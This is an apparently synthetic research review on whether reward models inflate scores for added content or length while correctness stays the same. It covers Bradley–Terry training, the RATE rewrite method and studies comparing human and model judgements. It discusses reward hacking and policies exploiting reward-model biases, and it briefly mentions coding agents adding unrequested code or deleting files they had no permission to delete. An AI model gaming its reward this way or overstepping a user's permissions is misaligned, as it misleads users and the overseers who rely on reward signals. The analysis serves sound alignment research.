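# Do reward models score responses higher for added content when correctness stays the same?

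## What it means for a reward model to favour added content

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use this number to train language models and to choose among candidate answers, so whatever raises it tends to become more common in what users read. Longer responses often score higher, as *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) and several later studies documented. The extra length can come from added content, such as a section, a detail, an edge case or an extra deliverable, that leaves the answer just as correct. It is less clear how reward models score such additions, and how much of any increase comes from the content rather than the length alone.

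### How reward models are trained and used

Training starts from comparisons. Human annotators, or a language model in their place, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a small head that turns the model's internal representation of prompt and response into one number. They then fit the network with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins:

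P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and R is the reward model. A gap of 1 point between the two scores gives a probability of σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, that the higher-scored response is preferred. A gap of 0.1 gives 52.5%. For each pair in the data, the training loss is −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

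The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself, and training on same-prompt pairs determines only the gaps between responses to one prompt. Gaps also can't be safely compared across reward models, because the choice of training loss can stretch or compress the scores. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 2's developers proposed a loss that requires a wider gap where annotators had rated the two responses further apart, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a scaled variant of the loss.

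A preference label records which response won but not why. In Liu and colleagues' running example, from the human feedback dataset PRISM, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions can change and advises the user to check a recent source. It is more accurate, but also longer and fuller, and the label doesn't show how much each property contributed to the preference. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to reward any of these properties. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes length bias to such correlations, since annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with more comprehensive ones.

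In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the trained reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers usually maximise the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the exact optimum of that objective, the odds of one response against another change by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With τ at 0.1, a gap of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148. Real training runs may not reach this optimum, but a small, consistent bonus for added content can still make responses with that content much more likely.

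Best-of-N sampling has the policy write N responses and gives the user the one with the highest score, without changing the policy itself. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside reinforcement learning and the filtering of training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means that the higher-scoring response is preferred only slightly more than half the time, but best-of-N always selects it. If all N responses are correct, the selection depends on whatever else the reward model favours. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which quality first rises with N and then falls, as high scores become a less reliable sign of good answers.

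Trained reward models are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a shift to rubrics, which are checklists for grading a response. An LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade responses, marks each item separately. The judge may share a reward model's tendencies, but evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

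### Five answers to one request

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks for a Python function that returns the average of a product's star ratings. The discussion below will refer back to five answers to this request.

- **(a)** Bare code that computes the right average:

```
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

- **(b)** The same code, followed by a paragraph that explains in three different ways that the function adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are.
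- **(c)** The same code with a docstring, a short description inside the function of what it accepts and returns.
- **(d)** The same code with two more lines, which return None when the list of ratings is empty.
- **(e)** The same function plus a command-line tool that reads ratings from a file and prints a table of averages, with options for sorting and export.

Version (b) contains padding, which is added text that carries no new information. Its explanation counts as padding because it only repeats what two lines of code already show, although an explanation could inform a beginner.

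The programmer very probably wants (d), because a newly listed product has no ratings, and (a) divides by zero and crashes on an empty list. The programmer didn't mention this case, but the request implies it, since any shop will meet it when it lists something new. A team that documents every function will want the docstring in (c), but someone who needs a throwaway script won't care about it.

The tool in (e) is an unrequested addition, meaning new functionality that the prompt neither asks for nor implies. Some programmers would welcome it, but all of them have to read it, and whoever keeps it has to maintain it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) observes that code written by AI agents contains redundant or unnecessary methods that reviewers routinely remove. A related fault is taking actions the user hasn't permitted. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), an agent is asked to clean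 up a folder that holds two junk files and an old backup of credentials, and it has permission to delete only the junk. Deleting the backup as well would do damage, whereas (e) only gives the user more than they asked for.

No published experiment appears to have used a trained reward model to compare anything like (e) with (a). The closest evidence is about prose, comments and docstrings.

### Length bias and coverage bias

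Length bias is a rise in score caused by more text, regardless of what the text says. Coverage is the number of distinct points, cases, features or deliverables in a response. Coverage bias is a rise in score caused by added content, beyond the rise from equally long padding, when correctness stays the same. Let y be a correct response, c some added content and p padding of the same length as c. Then y + c and y + p are the response with c or p inserted where it belongs, so a docstring goes inside the function.

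Total effect: R(x, y+c) − R(x, y)

Coverage effect: R(x, y+c) − R(x, y+p)

Subtracting the second from the first gives R(x, y+p) − R(x, y), the effect of length alone. Suppose the bare function scores 2.0, the function with a docstring 2.9, and the function with padding of the docstring's length 2.3. The total effect is 0.9, with 0.3 from length and 0.6 from coverage. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the version with the docstring has a 71% chance of beating the bare one and a 65% chance of beating the padded one.

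A bias is an average of such differences over many prompts. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) formalises it as an average treatment effect, E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same response with and without some attribute. *RATE* also shows that comparing the mean score of responses that happen to have the attribute with the mean score of those that lack it mixes in everything else that differs between the groups. For example, if negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a measured effect of sentiment is partly an effect of typos. Comparing documented with undocumented code would have the same problem, since programmers who write docstrings may also write better functions. Editing a response to add or remove the attribute avoids this problem, but a language model told to change one attribute tends to change others as well.

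These are working definitions, and the terms "coverage bias" and "coverage effect" are not standard. Few studies score the padded version y+p. Most report something close to the total effect and call it length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines length bias as a preference for longer responses even when the added length contributes nothing of substance, but its sample pair does not quite fit that definition. The short response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one is wordier, but it also mentions jogging and cycling, a duration of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. If it scores higher, the cause could be the extra words or the extra facts.

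It is still feasible to control for padding. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) included a condition that repeats a response three times, which adds length but no information. The repeated version won less than half of its comparisons with ordinary responses, while responses written to be more detailed won more than half. The evaluator was GPT-4 as an LLM judge, so trained reward models may behave differently. In a study of social bias, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) replaced the sentence under comparison with an unrelated one of almost exactly the same word count from elsewhere in its dataset. The same technique would work for testing coverage.

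The choice of padding matters. Text repeated three times is irritating in a way that a wordy paraphrase is not, and a reward model may score it lower for that reason. If a reward model adds nothing for the docstring and subtracts half a point for padding, the coverage effect is +0.5 even though the docstring did not raise the score. A study that aims to separate the effect of content from that of length therefore needs scores for the unpadded original, the padded version and the version with added content.

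### Why correctness is hard to hold fixed

Correctness counts as held fixed when both versions of a response give the same verified answer or pass the same tests. Two versions of a piece of code can meet this condition and still differ in correctness, because the added part can be wrong. The docstring may describe a rounded result when the function doesn't round. If (d) returned 0 instead of None for an empty list, the shop would show every new product as its worst-rated. Tests written for the averaging function never run the command-line tool in (e), so (a) and (e) would pass the same tests even if the tool crashed on startup.

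Tests also miss faults in the part they do cover. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) examined HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and found 18 defects in the benchmark's own reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten had faulty logic, three were too slow, and five failed on corner cases such as an empty list, which is the weakness of version (a). The same project built HumanEval+, with 80 times as many tests. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) reported that even stricter tests, written by a human expert, showed four reference solutions in HumanEval+ to be wrong, compared with 11 in the original. Tests can also reject correct code. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) shows a problem from MBPP, another common benchmark, in which a mistaken test rejects every correct solution.

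Such gaps can make coverage bias look larger or smaller than it is. If no test contains an empty list, (a) and (d) look equally correct, and a reward model that scores (d) higher looks biased even though it ranked the better program first. If the added content has a fault that no test catches, the two versions also look equally correct, and scoring the longer one higher is a worse error than it appears.

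Correctness is easier to hold constant in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that a writer can shorten or lengthen the solution to a maths question while the answer stays correct. However, a longer solution may reach the right answer through a false step. Ordinary prose has no test suite, so each added claim must be checked separately.

### When added content deserves a higher score

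A reward model that scored (d) no higher than (a) would be a poor guide to what programmers want. Completeness can be part of quality, and evaluators often ask for it. A well-known prompt for LLM judges, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider depth and "level of detail" but also not to let length influence the verdict. Developers who train a reward model on such verdicts are therefore training it to reward coverage to some extent.

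Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore want the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the altered response higher to be close to the share in which people prefer it, rather than zero. That standard is sensible where people have read both versions carefully. It is less helpful for (e), because an annotator can be impressed by a command-line tool in half a minute and will never have to maintain it. In that case, a reward model that agrees with annotators has learned their preferences, but those preferences may not serve the user.

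On this basis, (d) deserves a bonus but (b) does not. The docstring in (c) deserves one if the prompt or the surrounding code suggests that documentation is welcome. A bonus for (e) is the hardest to defend, since nothing in the request suggests that the user wants a tool.

The size of a bonus matters as well as its sign. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with many equally correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues check whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the margin between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. *One Bias After Another* sets a similar target, that verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect response. For the shop's function, the test is whether an unrequested tool can outweigh a bug. If the tool adds 0.8 points and a wrong average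 subtracts only 0.5, the broken program with the tool scores higher than the correct two lines.

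## Correlations between reward, length and information

The first evidence that reward models favour longer answers came from scoring large batches of ordinary outputs and comparing the scores with the answers' lengths. Nobody had edited the answers to change only their length, so the longer ones could also have been fuller, better written or more often correct.

### Early measurements

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues scored 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned language model with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a collection of human judgements on assistant dialogues. Scores tended to rise with length. The paper calls the correlation strong, but the Pearson coefficients in its appendix are only 0.39, 0.28 and 0.18 for models built on BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in scores that length accounted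 for, which was about 15% for BLOOMZ and 3% for Alpaca.

These correlations pool answers to different prompts, whose scores are not directly comparable. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating length with score within each set of eight. The study trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack infers preferences from upvotes on technical questions at Stack Exchange. RLCD is a synthetic dataset in which a language model wrote the preferred and rejected replies under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful.

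| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | Length–score correlation within a prompt | Mean output length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from comparing a policy's outputs before and after reinforcement learning. Singhal and colleagues grouped the outputs by length, in bins 20 tokens (words or word fragments) wide, and measured how much the mean score rose in each bin. They took the weighted average of these rises as the gain that length could not explain. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but the average rise among outputs of similar length was only 0.02. Few WebGPT or Stack outputs from before training were as long as those from after it,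 so they repeated the calculation with a stronger penalty on drifting from the original model. The share of the gain that length could not explain was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD.

They also trained policies without a learned reward model, using the formula 1 − |length/L − 1| as the reward, which is highest when an output's length equals the target L. A panel of prompted language models compared these policies' outputs with the original model's. The policies trained only for length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

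Length alone doesn't explain those wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the original model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these outputs were longer on average (141 tokens) than the length-trained policy's (118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift discourages repetitive filler, so the policy reaches its target length by writing more descriptively. If so, a reward that measures only length can still lead the policy to add content.

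The direction of the correlation depends on the quality the reward model is trained to score. A reward model that the same researchers trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest reply.

Later figures are mostly lower. *One Bias After Another* reports rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 on RewardBench 2 for two recent Llama-based reward models, and some newer models penalise length. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on a synthetic training dataset, reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. These correlations are calculated across whole datasets, so they can't be compared directly with the within-prompt figures from 2023.

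### How correctness alone can produce a correlation

Imagine a scorer that gives 3 points to a correct answer and 1 point to an incorrect one, and ignores everything else. A policy writes eight answers to the same question:

| | Lengths (tokens) | Score of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Correct answers | 80, 100, 120, 140 | 3 |

The correlation between length and score is 0.67, the same as the RLCD figure. The longer answers score higher only because they are more often correct, as might happen if the policy makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working. Adding 40 tokens to any of these answers without changing its correctness would not change its score, whether the tokens contained an edge case or padding, so length bias and coverage bias are both zero.

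Grouping by length does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that after reinforcement learning the policy writes only the four correct answers, each equally often. The mean score rises from 2 to 3 and the mean length from 90 to 110 tokens. Among answers of 80 or 100 tokens the mean score also rises from 2 to 3, but among those of 120 or 140 it stays at 3. No answers of 40 or 60 tokens remain for comparison. If equal numbers of answers are sampled before and after training, the weighted average rise across the other two groups is 8/14, or 0.57 points. The method would therefore attribute 43% of the gain to length, although length has no effect on the scores.

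Correctness, length and coverage can also increase together in real outputs. In one of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT examples, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model's answer was paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it was iron nails and aluminium nails, which is correct, followed by several sentences on why a magnet would not work on the other mixtures. A higher score for the second answer could reflect any of the three changes.

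However, better answers are unlikely to explain the whole correlation between length and reward on WebGPT. The reward model agreed with human preferences on only 61.5% of held-out pairs, which is low for a model that would favour longer responses only because they are better. When it was confident but wrong about a training pair, it had usually favoured the longer response.

That is good evidence of a shortcut, but the shortcut may not be length itself. Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward models on subsets of pairs chosen so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation fell to −0.09 on Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. They took the RLCD result as a sign that length bias is hard to eliminate. The model may instead have learned to reward some kind of content that usually makes an answer longer, and balancing the lengths would not remove that preference.

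### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why LLM judges prefer longer answers by splitting the quality of a response into two parts. Desirability is the probability that an evaluator will accept the response. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. For a response z to an instruction x, the proposed relation is:

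Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Q is quality, D is desirability and H is information mass. Hu and colleagues measure H as conditional entropy, using a matrix-based method that goes back to John von Neumann. This statistical measure doesn't show how many distinct facts the text contains or whether they are true. Hu and colleagues don't measure D separately. They prompt a model to write in styles that should make its answers more or less acceptable, while keeping the entropy roughly constant, and see how often the answers win.

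In the main experiments, GPT-4 answered 805 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark in each style, and GPT-4 as a judge compared these answers with its ordinary ones. Answers written to be biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic won far less than half the time, while logical or relevant ones won more than half. Answers to a "verbose" prompt, which asked for trivial information, unrelated details and tangential anecdotes, also lost heavily. An anecdote can be new information, so this judge did not reward every addition. But an unrelated anecdote is much easier to dismiss than the command-line tool in version (e) of the ratings function, which at least concerns the same data.

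To vary information mass, the researchers asked for either concise answers limited to the most crucial points or detailed answers covering all relevant aspects. The judge preferred the concise answers to the ordinary ones in 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed answers in 65.8%. Human evaluators, 25 people working in or researching technology, preferred both less often, choosing the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 61.6%. When the comparison answer came from the same 200-word range, the judge preferred the concise answers in 28.4% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 55.4%. Matching lengths therefore reduced the advantage of detail, but answers of similar length also tend to contain similar amounts of information, so the reduction does not show whether the judge had been rewarding length or information.

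A further experiment specified the length directly. The win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for those of 800 to 1,000. Entropy rose throughout. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That is plausible, but without an independent measure of desirability, their account could explain almost any fall. They also define desirability as the chance that an evaluator accepts a response, which is very close to the win rate it is meant to explain.

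When the judge was the much smaller Llama3-8B, answers that repeated the same text three times did significantly better, which suggests that weaker judges reward length even without new information.

All these tests of the two-part account used LLM judges, not trained reward models. Hu and colleagues also used ten trained reward models to score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest. For nine of the ten, the average score rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. Hu and colleagues did not report reward-model scores for the repeated or verbose answers, so these results can't separate the effect of added content from that of added length. The three kinds of answer may also have differed in correctness.

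*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on what happens when developers correct one bias at a time, cites evidence that rewards stop rising steeply with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. The paper suggests that each further token adds less information. It also acknowledges that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness.

### Length and information in human ratings

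Reward models may inherit their preference for length from annotators. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined annotators' preference for length in the PRISM dataset, where 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The analysis compared the answers each participant received to the same prompt, and adjusted for the model that wrote each answer, its position on the screen and eleven other features of the text.

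An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, the largest association of any feature. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and higher informational density was associated with 0.51 fewer.

The way Chen and colleagues define density makes it doubtful that their results show people rewarding words rather than information. They count numbers, and capitalised words that don't begin a sentence, per 100 words. A 50-word answer with five such items therefore has the same density as a 100-word answer with ten. When the analysis estimates the association with length at a given density, the longer answer contains more names and figures in total. The density coefficient of −0.51 describes the association with having more of these items in an answer of the same length. Neither coefficient measures the value of adding a paragraph of facts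 compared with adding a paragraph of padding.

Density is also a crude measure of information, since a clear explanation of why a program crashes may contain no names or figures. Participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, but density had almost no association with that rating. They may have treated length as a sign of informativeness, or the longer answers may have contained more of what they wanted to know. Length was more strongly associated with ratings when the prompt was longer and when the conversation was about a controversial topic, where a fuller answer may be more useful.

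The participants used late-2023 models with capped response lengths, and half of the responses had 57 words or fewer. At that length, an additional sentence may be the first explanation the reader gets. The ratings do not show whether the same people would want another section in an 800-word answer. Chen and colleagues also did not independently check factual correctness, so greater accuracy could explain some of the preference.

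### Coverage bias in observational data

If longer answers to a prompt usually score higher, best-of-N sampling will tend to pick longer answers, whatever the cause of the correlation. This would happen even with the invented scorer that looks only at correctness. But predicting how the score changes when a developer adds a section to an already correct answer requires knowing the cause.

Comparing only verified correct answers to one prompt would remove the explanation in the invented example, but it would not separate length from coverage, because answers that make more points usually contain more words. In Hu and colleagues' data, average entropy rose with every increase in the requested length. A regression could include both word count and the number of distinct points, but it would depend on the unusual answers where the two diverge, such as a terse list of edge cases or a rambling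 explanation of one idea. Those answers probably differ in clarity too, so correlations measured on edited pairs are easier to interpret.

A correlation near zero does not rule out coverage bias either. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for a useful edge case and subtracts 0.5 points for padding of the same length. If half of the longer answers contain the edge case and the other half contain padding, longer and shorter answers have the same average score. Length and score are then uncorrelated, but the coverage effect, meaning the score difference between the edge case and the padding, is a full point. A model that added a fixed amount for every token would instead show a strong correlation and no coverage effect.

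## Rewriting prose answers to add or remove content

Researchers usually make edited pairs in prose by giving an answer to a language model with an instruction such as "make this longer, but change nothing else". Because the model tends to change other things too, much of the work is separating the intended change from the others.

### Why a single rewrite misleads

Reber and colleagues show the problem with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. One review began with "I" and was full of typos. GPT-4o rewrote the opening sentence to begin with "Had" and also corrected that sentence's spelling. ArmoRM, a reward model whose scores in these examples mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.18, gave the original 0.0520 and the rewrite 0.0618. The corrected spelling is a much likelier cause of this 0.0098 increase than the change of first letter. When GPT-4o rewrote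 its own version to begin with "If", again a vowel, the score was 0.0620, only 0.0002 higher.

Rewriting also tends to tidy the formatting and make the wording more like GPT-4o's. In a test of sentiment, GPT-4o changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size" in a question about folding clothes. It also often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite, until the researchers told it not to.

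### Rewriting twice

Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, or RATE, deals with these side effects by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. Both texts have then been through the language model, so both should carry its habits. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated effect δ for a single answer depends on where that answer started:

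If y lacks the attribute: δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

If y has the attribute: δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

The mean of δ over all answers estimates the average treatment effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate means for answers that originally had the attribute and answers that lacked it, and find that these can differ substantially. For coverage, the mean over answers that lacked the attribute is the closest measure of how the score changes when content is added to a correct answer.

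Suppose a dataset contains two answers to why bread goes stale, one short and badly spelled, the other long and tidy. Suppose also that the reward model adds 0.4 points for length and 0.5 for tidiness, and that the language model used to rewrite the answers tidies every one.

| Starting answer | Original score | Score after one rewrite | Score after two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, untidy | 1.0 | 1.9 (long, tidy) | 1.5 (brief, tidy) |
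| Long, tidy | 1.9 | 1.5 (brief, tidy) | 1.9 (long, tidy) |

Comparing the two originals gives a length effect of 0.9. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.9 for the brief answer and 0.4 for the long one, an average of 0.65. RATE compares 1.9 with 1.5 in both rows and gets the correct effect, 0.4.

The single rewrite fails here because tidying could raise only the brief answer's score. If the long answer had been equally untidy, it would have scored 1.4 before being shortened and 1.5 after, giving a length effect of −0.1. The average of 0.9 and −0.1 is 0.4, so the errors would have cancelled. They don't cancel if a researcher only ever adds content to short answers, so every estimate includes the bonus for tidiness.

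### The two assumptions

RATE gives an unbiased estimate under two assumptions. One is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. If lengthening an answer corrects its typos, then shortening must correct them just as often. The other is additivity, which means that the score splits into two separate parts:

R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ)

W is the attribute under study, Z stands for properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for properties it may change, such as spelling. Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's leaves the effect of W plus a difference between two values of R₂. If side effects are equally likely in both directions, that difference averages to zero.

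Additivity would fail if the hypothetical reward model gave its 0.4 points for length only to tidy answers. Extra length would then add 0.4 to the tidy answer's score and nothing to the untidy one's, so the true average effect would be 0.2. RATE would still estimate 0.4 because it compares only tidy texts.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could predict the right answer. They replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. Making a film review longer should hardly change how positive it is. They assembled eleven datasets, each with a stronger link between length and sentiment than the one before, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews then produced a large false effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

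This is good evidence that RATE removes misleading patterns in the original data, but weaker evidence that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. Extra facts in a longer review are unlikely to affect a sentiment classifier's score, but they might affect a reward model's.

### Estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three open reward models. They varied length in answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from a Reddit forum, and varied complexity and helpfulness in answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant responses. Length affected FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1's scores less than a comparison of average scores suggested. OffsetBias-RM, which NCSOFT built to correct several biases in FsfairX, did not have FsfairX's remaining length bias but penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and did not penalise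 complexity. From these results, Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of how earlier studies measured it.

The paper prints ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly sampled ELI5 answers and their rewrites. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the first rewrite is compared with the second, the longer version scores higher in only five, and the average gain falls to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but the choice of comparison accounts for almost all of the apparent effect in this sample.

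One example printed in full is an answer about why people feel better after shaking their limbs following a stretch. The original scored 0.113, a longer rewrite 0.127, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests a bonus for length, while comparing the two rewrites suggests a penalty. The longer rewrite mostly explains the same mechanism in more words, so this example is closer to a test of padding than of added content.

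The complexity rewrites are even weaker evidence about coverage, because most of the printed examples keep the content and replace plain words with ornate ones. In one, a football team has "bestowed a philanthropic gift" on a children's charity. A reward model's scores could be unaffected by that kind of complexity and still rise when a response gains an extra section.

In some HelpSteer examples, GPT-4o's rewrite added content and ArmoRM scored it lower than the original. One original answer was the single word "Drama". GPT-4o expanded it into an ornate account of drama's many forms, and the score fell from 0.098 to 0.068. Another answer, "Horse racing", became a description of the sport, and the score fell from 0.082 to 0.050. A third gave only the name of an energy park and a figure of $65 billion. GPT-4o expanded it into prose, and the score fell from 0.067 to 0.012. The prompts had probably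 asked for a label or an extracted fact. GPT-4o did not see the prompts while rewriting, so it could not tell that a longer answer would be unwelcome.

These cases show that added content does not raise the score for every request, but leave open how ArmoRM scores extra content in answers to open questions that don't ask for a single word.

### Facts that a second rewrite cannot restore

RATE works well for typos because both rewrites correct them. But a language model can delete a fact while shortening an answer, and the shortened text doesn't show what was removed when the model lengthens it again.

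One HelpSteer prompt asked for examples of songs that were hits in the early 2000s. The original answer listed five, with chart positions. When told to make the answer less helpful, GPT-4o wrote only "Here are some songs from the 2000s", with no songs. When told to make that sentence more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still listed no songs. The three versions scored 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. RATE compares the last two and finds an effect of 0.009, although removing the list had lowered the score by 0.043. In another example, GPT-4o reduced an answer about treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking", and its attempt to restore the answer asked the user what they wanted to know about pills. The score fell from 0.164 to 0.047 and then to 0.040, so in RATE's comparison the version meant to be more helpful scored lower than the less helpful one.

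A rewrite meant to remove content can also leave some of it in. One ELI5 answer listed the advantages of solid-state drives in a few words each. GPT-4o expanded the points into explanations, which raised the score from 0.134 to 0.174. When it shortened the list again, it kept some of the explanation, including a remark that small drives suit compact devices, and the score dropped only to 0.163. RATE counts the difference of 0.010 between the two rewrites as the effect of length. The shortened list still scored 0.029 higher than the original. RATE treats that whole gap as a side effect of rewriting, but some of it may have come from the explanations that stayed in.

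Both kinds of error shrink the estimated effect of content. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points if an answer is long and 0.2 for each fact. Expanding a brief answer with two facts into a long one with five then has a true effect of 0.1 + 3 × 0.2, or 0.7. If the original is the long answer, shortening it leaves two facts and lengthening the result adds only words, so the two rewrites differ by 0.1. If the original is the brief answer, lengthening it adds three facts and shortening the result removes only one, so the rewrites differ by 0.3. With equal numbers of long and brief originals, RATE would report an effect of 0.2.

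The opposite problem arises when studying length rather than coverage. Changes in the number of facts are then a side effect, and the first assumption requires lengthened and shortened answers to contain the same number of facts on average. That is unlikely, since adding facts is an easy way to make an answer longer. If lengthened answers contained one more fact on average than shortened ones, the estimated length effect for this invented model would be 0.3 instead of 0.1.

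The eight ELI5 examples allow a rough check for side effects of rewriting. An answer that is lengthened and then shortened, or the reverse, should return to its original length, so any remaining differences should be side effects. All four originally short answers scored higher after both rewrites, by 0.025 on average. The four originally long answers scored 0.009 lower on average, although two of them scored higher. Rewriting would produce this pattern if it permanently removed content from the long answers, or if it tidied the answers and the short originals were messier to begin with. In either case, RATE's small length effects are not evidence that reward models ignore added content.

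The measured effect also depends on the instruction given to the language model. Reber and colleagues point out that a researcher studying helpfulness could ask for a more helpful answer, or for one that is more helpful by "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The longer instruction asks for added content, so the measured effect of helpfulness is partly an effect of that content. A high score for helpfulness could then result from coverage bias, from the reward model correctly favouring content the user needs, or from both.

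A more reliable test of coverage would remove a known sentence and then restore it. The language model could then polish both versions, so that its tendencies affected them equally. Somebody would still need to check that the sentence was true and that polishing had not altered it. None of the RATE experiments held correctness fixed in this way. For example, the list of early-2000s hits included a song listed as reaching number one in 2008.

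### Verbose answers in human and model comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to compare reward models with people. They tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. All four were trained on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs, published by the developer Skywork. The study covered five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

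To create pairs that differ in length, GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It then lengthened each answer and shortened the result, and the longer and shortened versions formed a pair. Lengthening first avoids the loss seen in the list of songs, where deletion came first, but added facts can still survive the shortening.

Three people judged each pair, could declare a tie, and had to explain their choice. After the researchers removed ties and split votes, 89 length pairs remained. The majority chose the longer version in 33.7% of these pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1% on average. The models therefore seem to score whatever the rewriting added too highly.

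The size of the preference is less certain. Treated as a share of 89 independent pairs, 60.1% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The models choose the longer answer 26.4 points more often than people do, and this gap is easier to distinguish from chance. It also means that the miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority, must be at least 26.4%.

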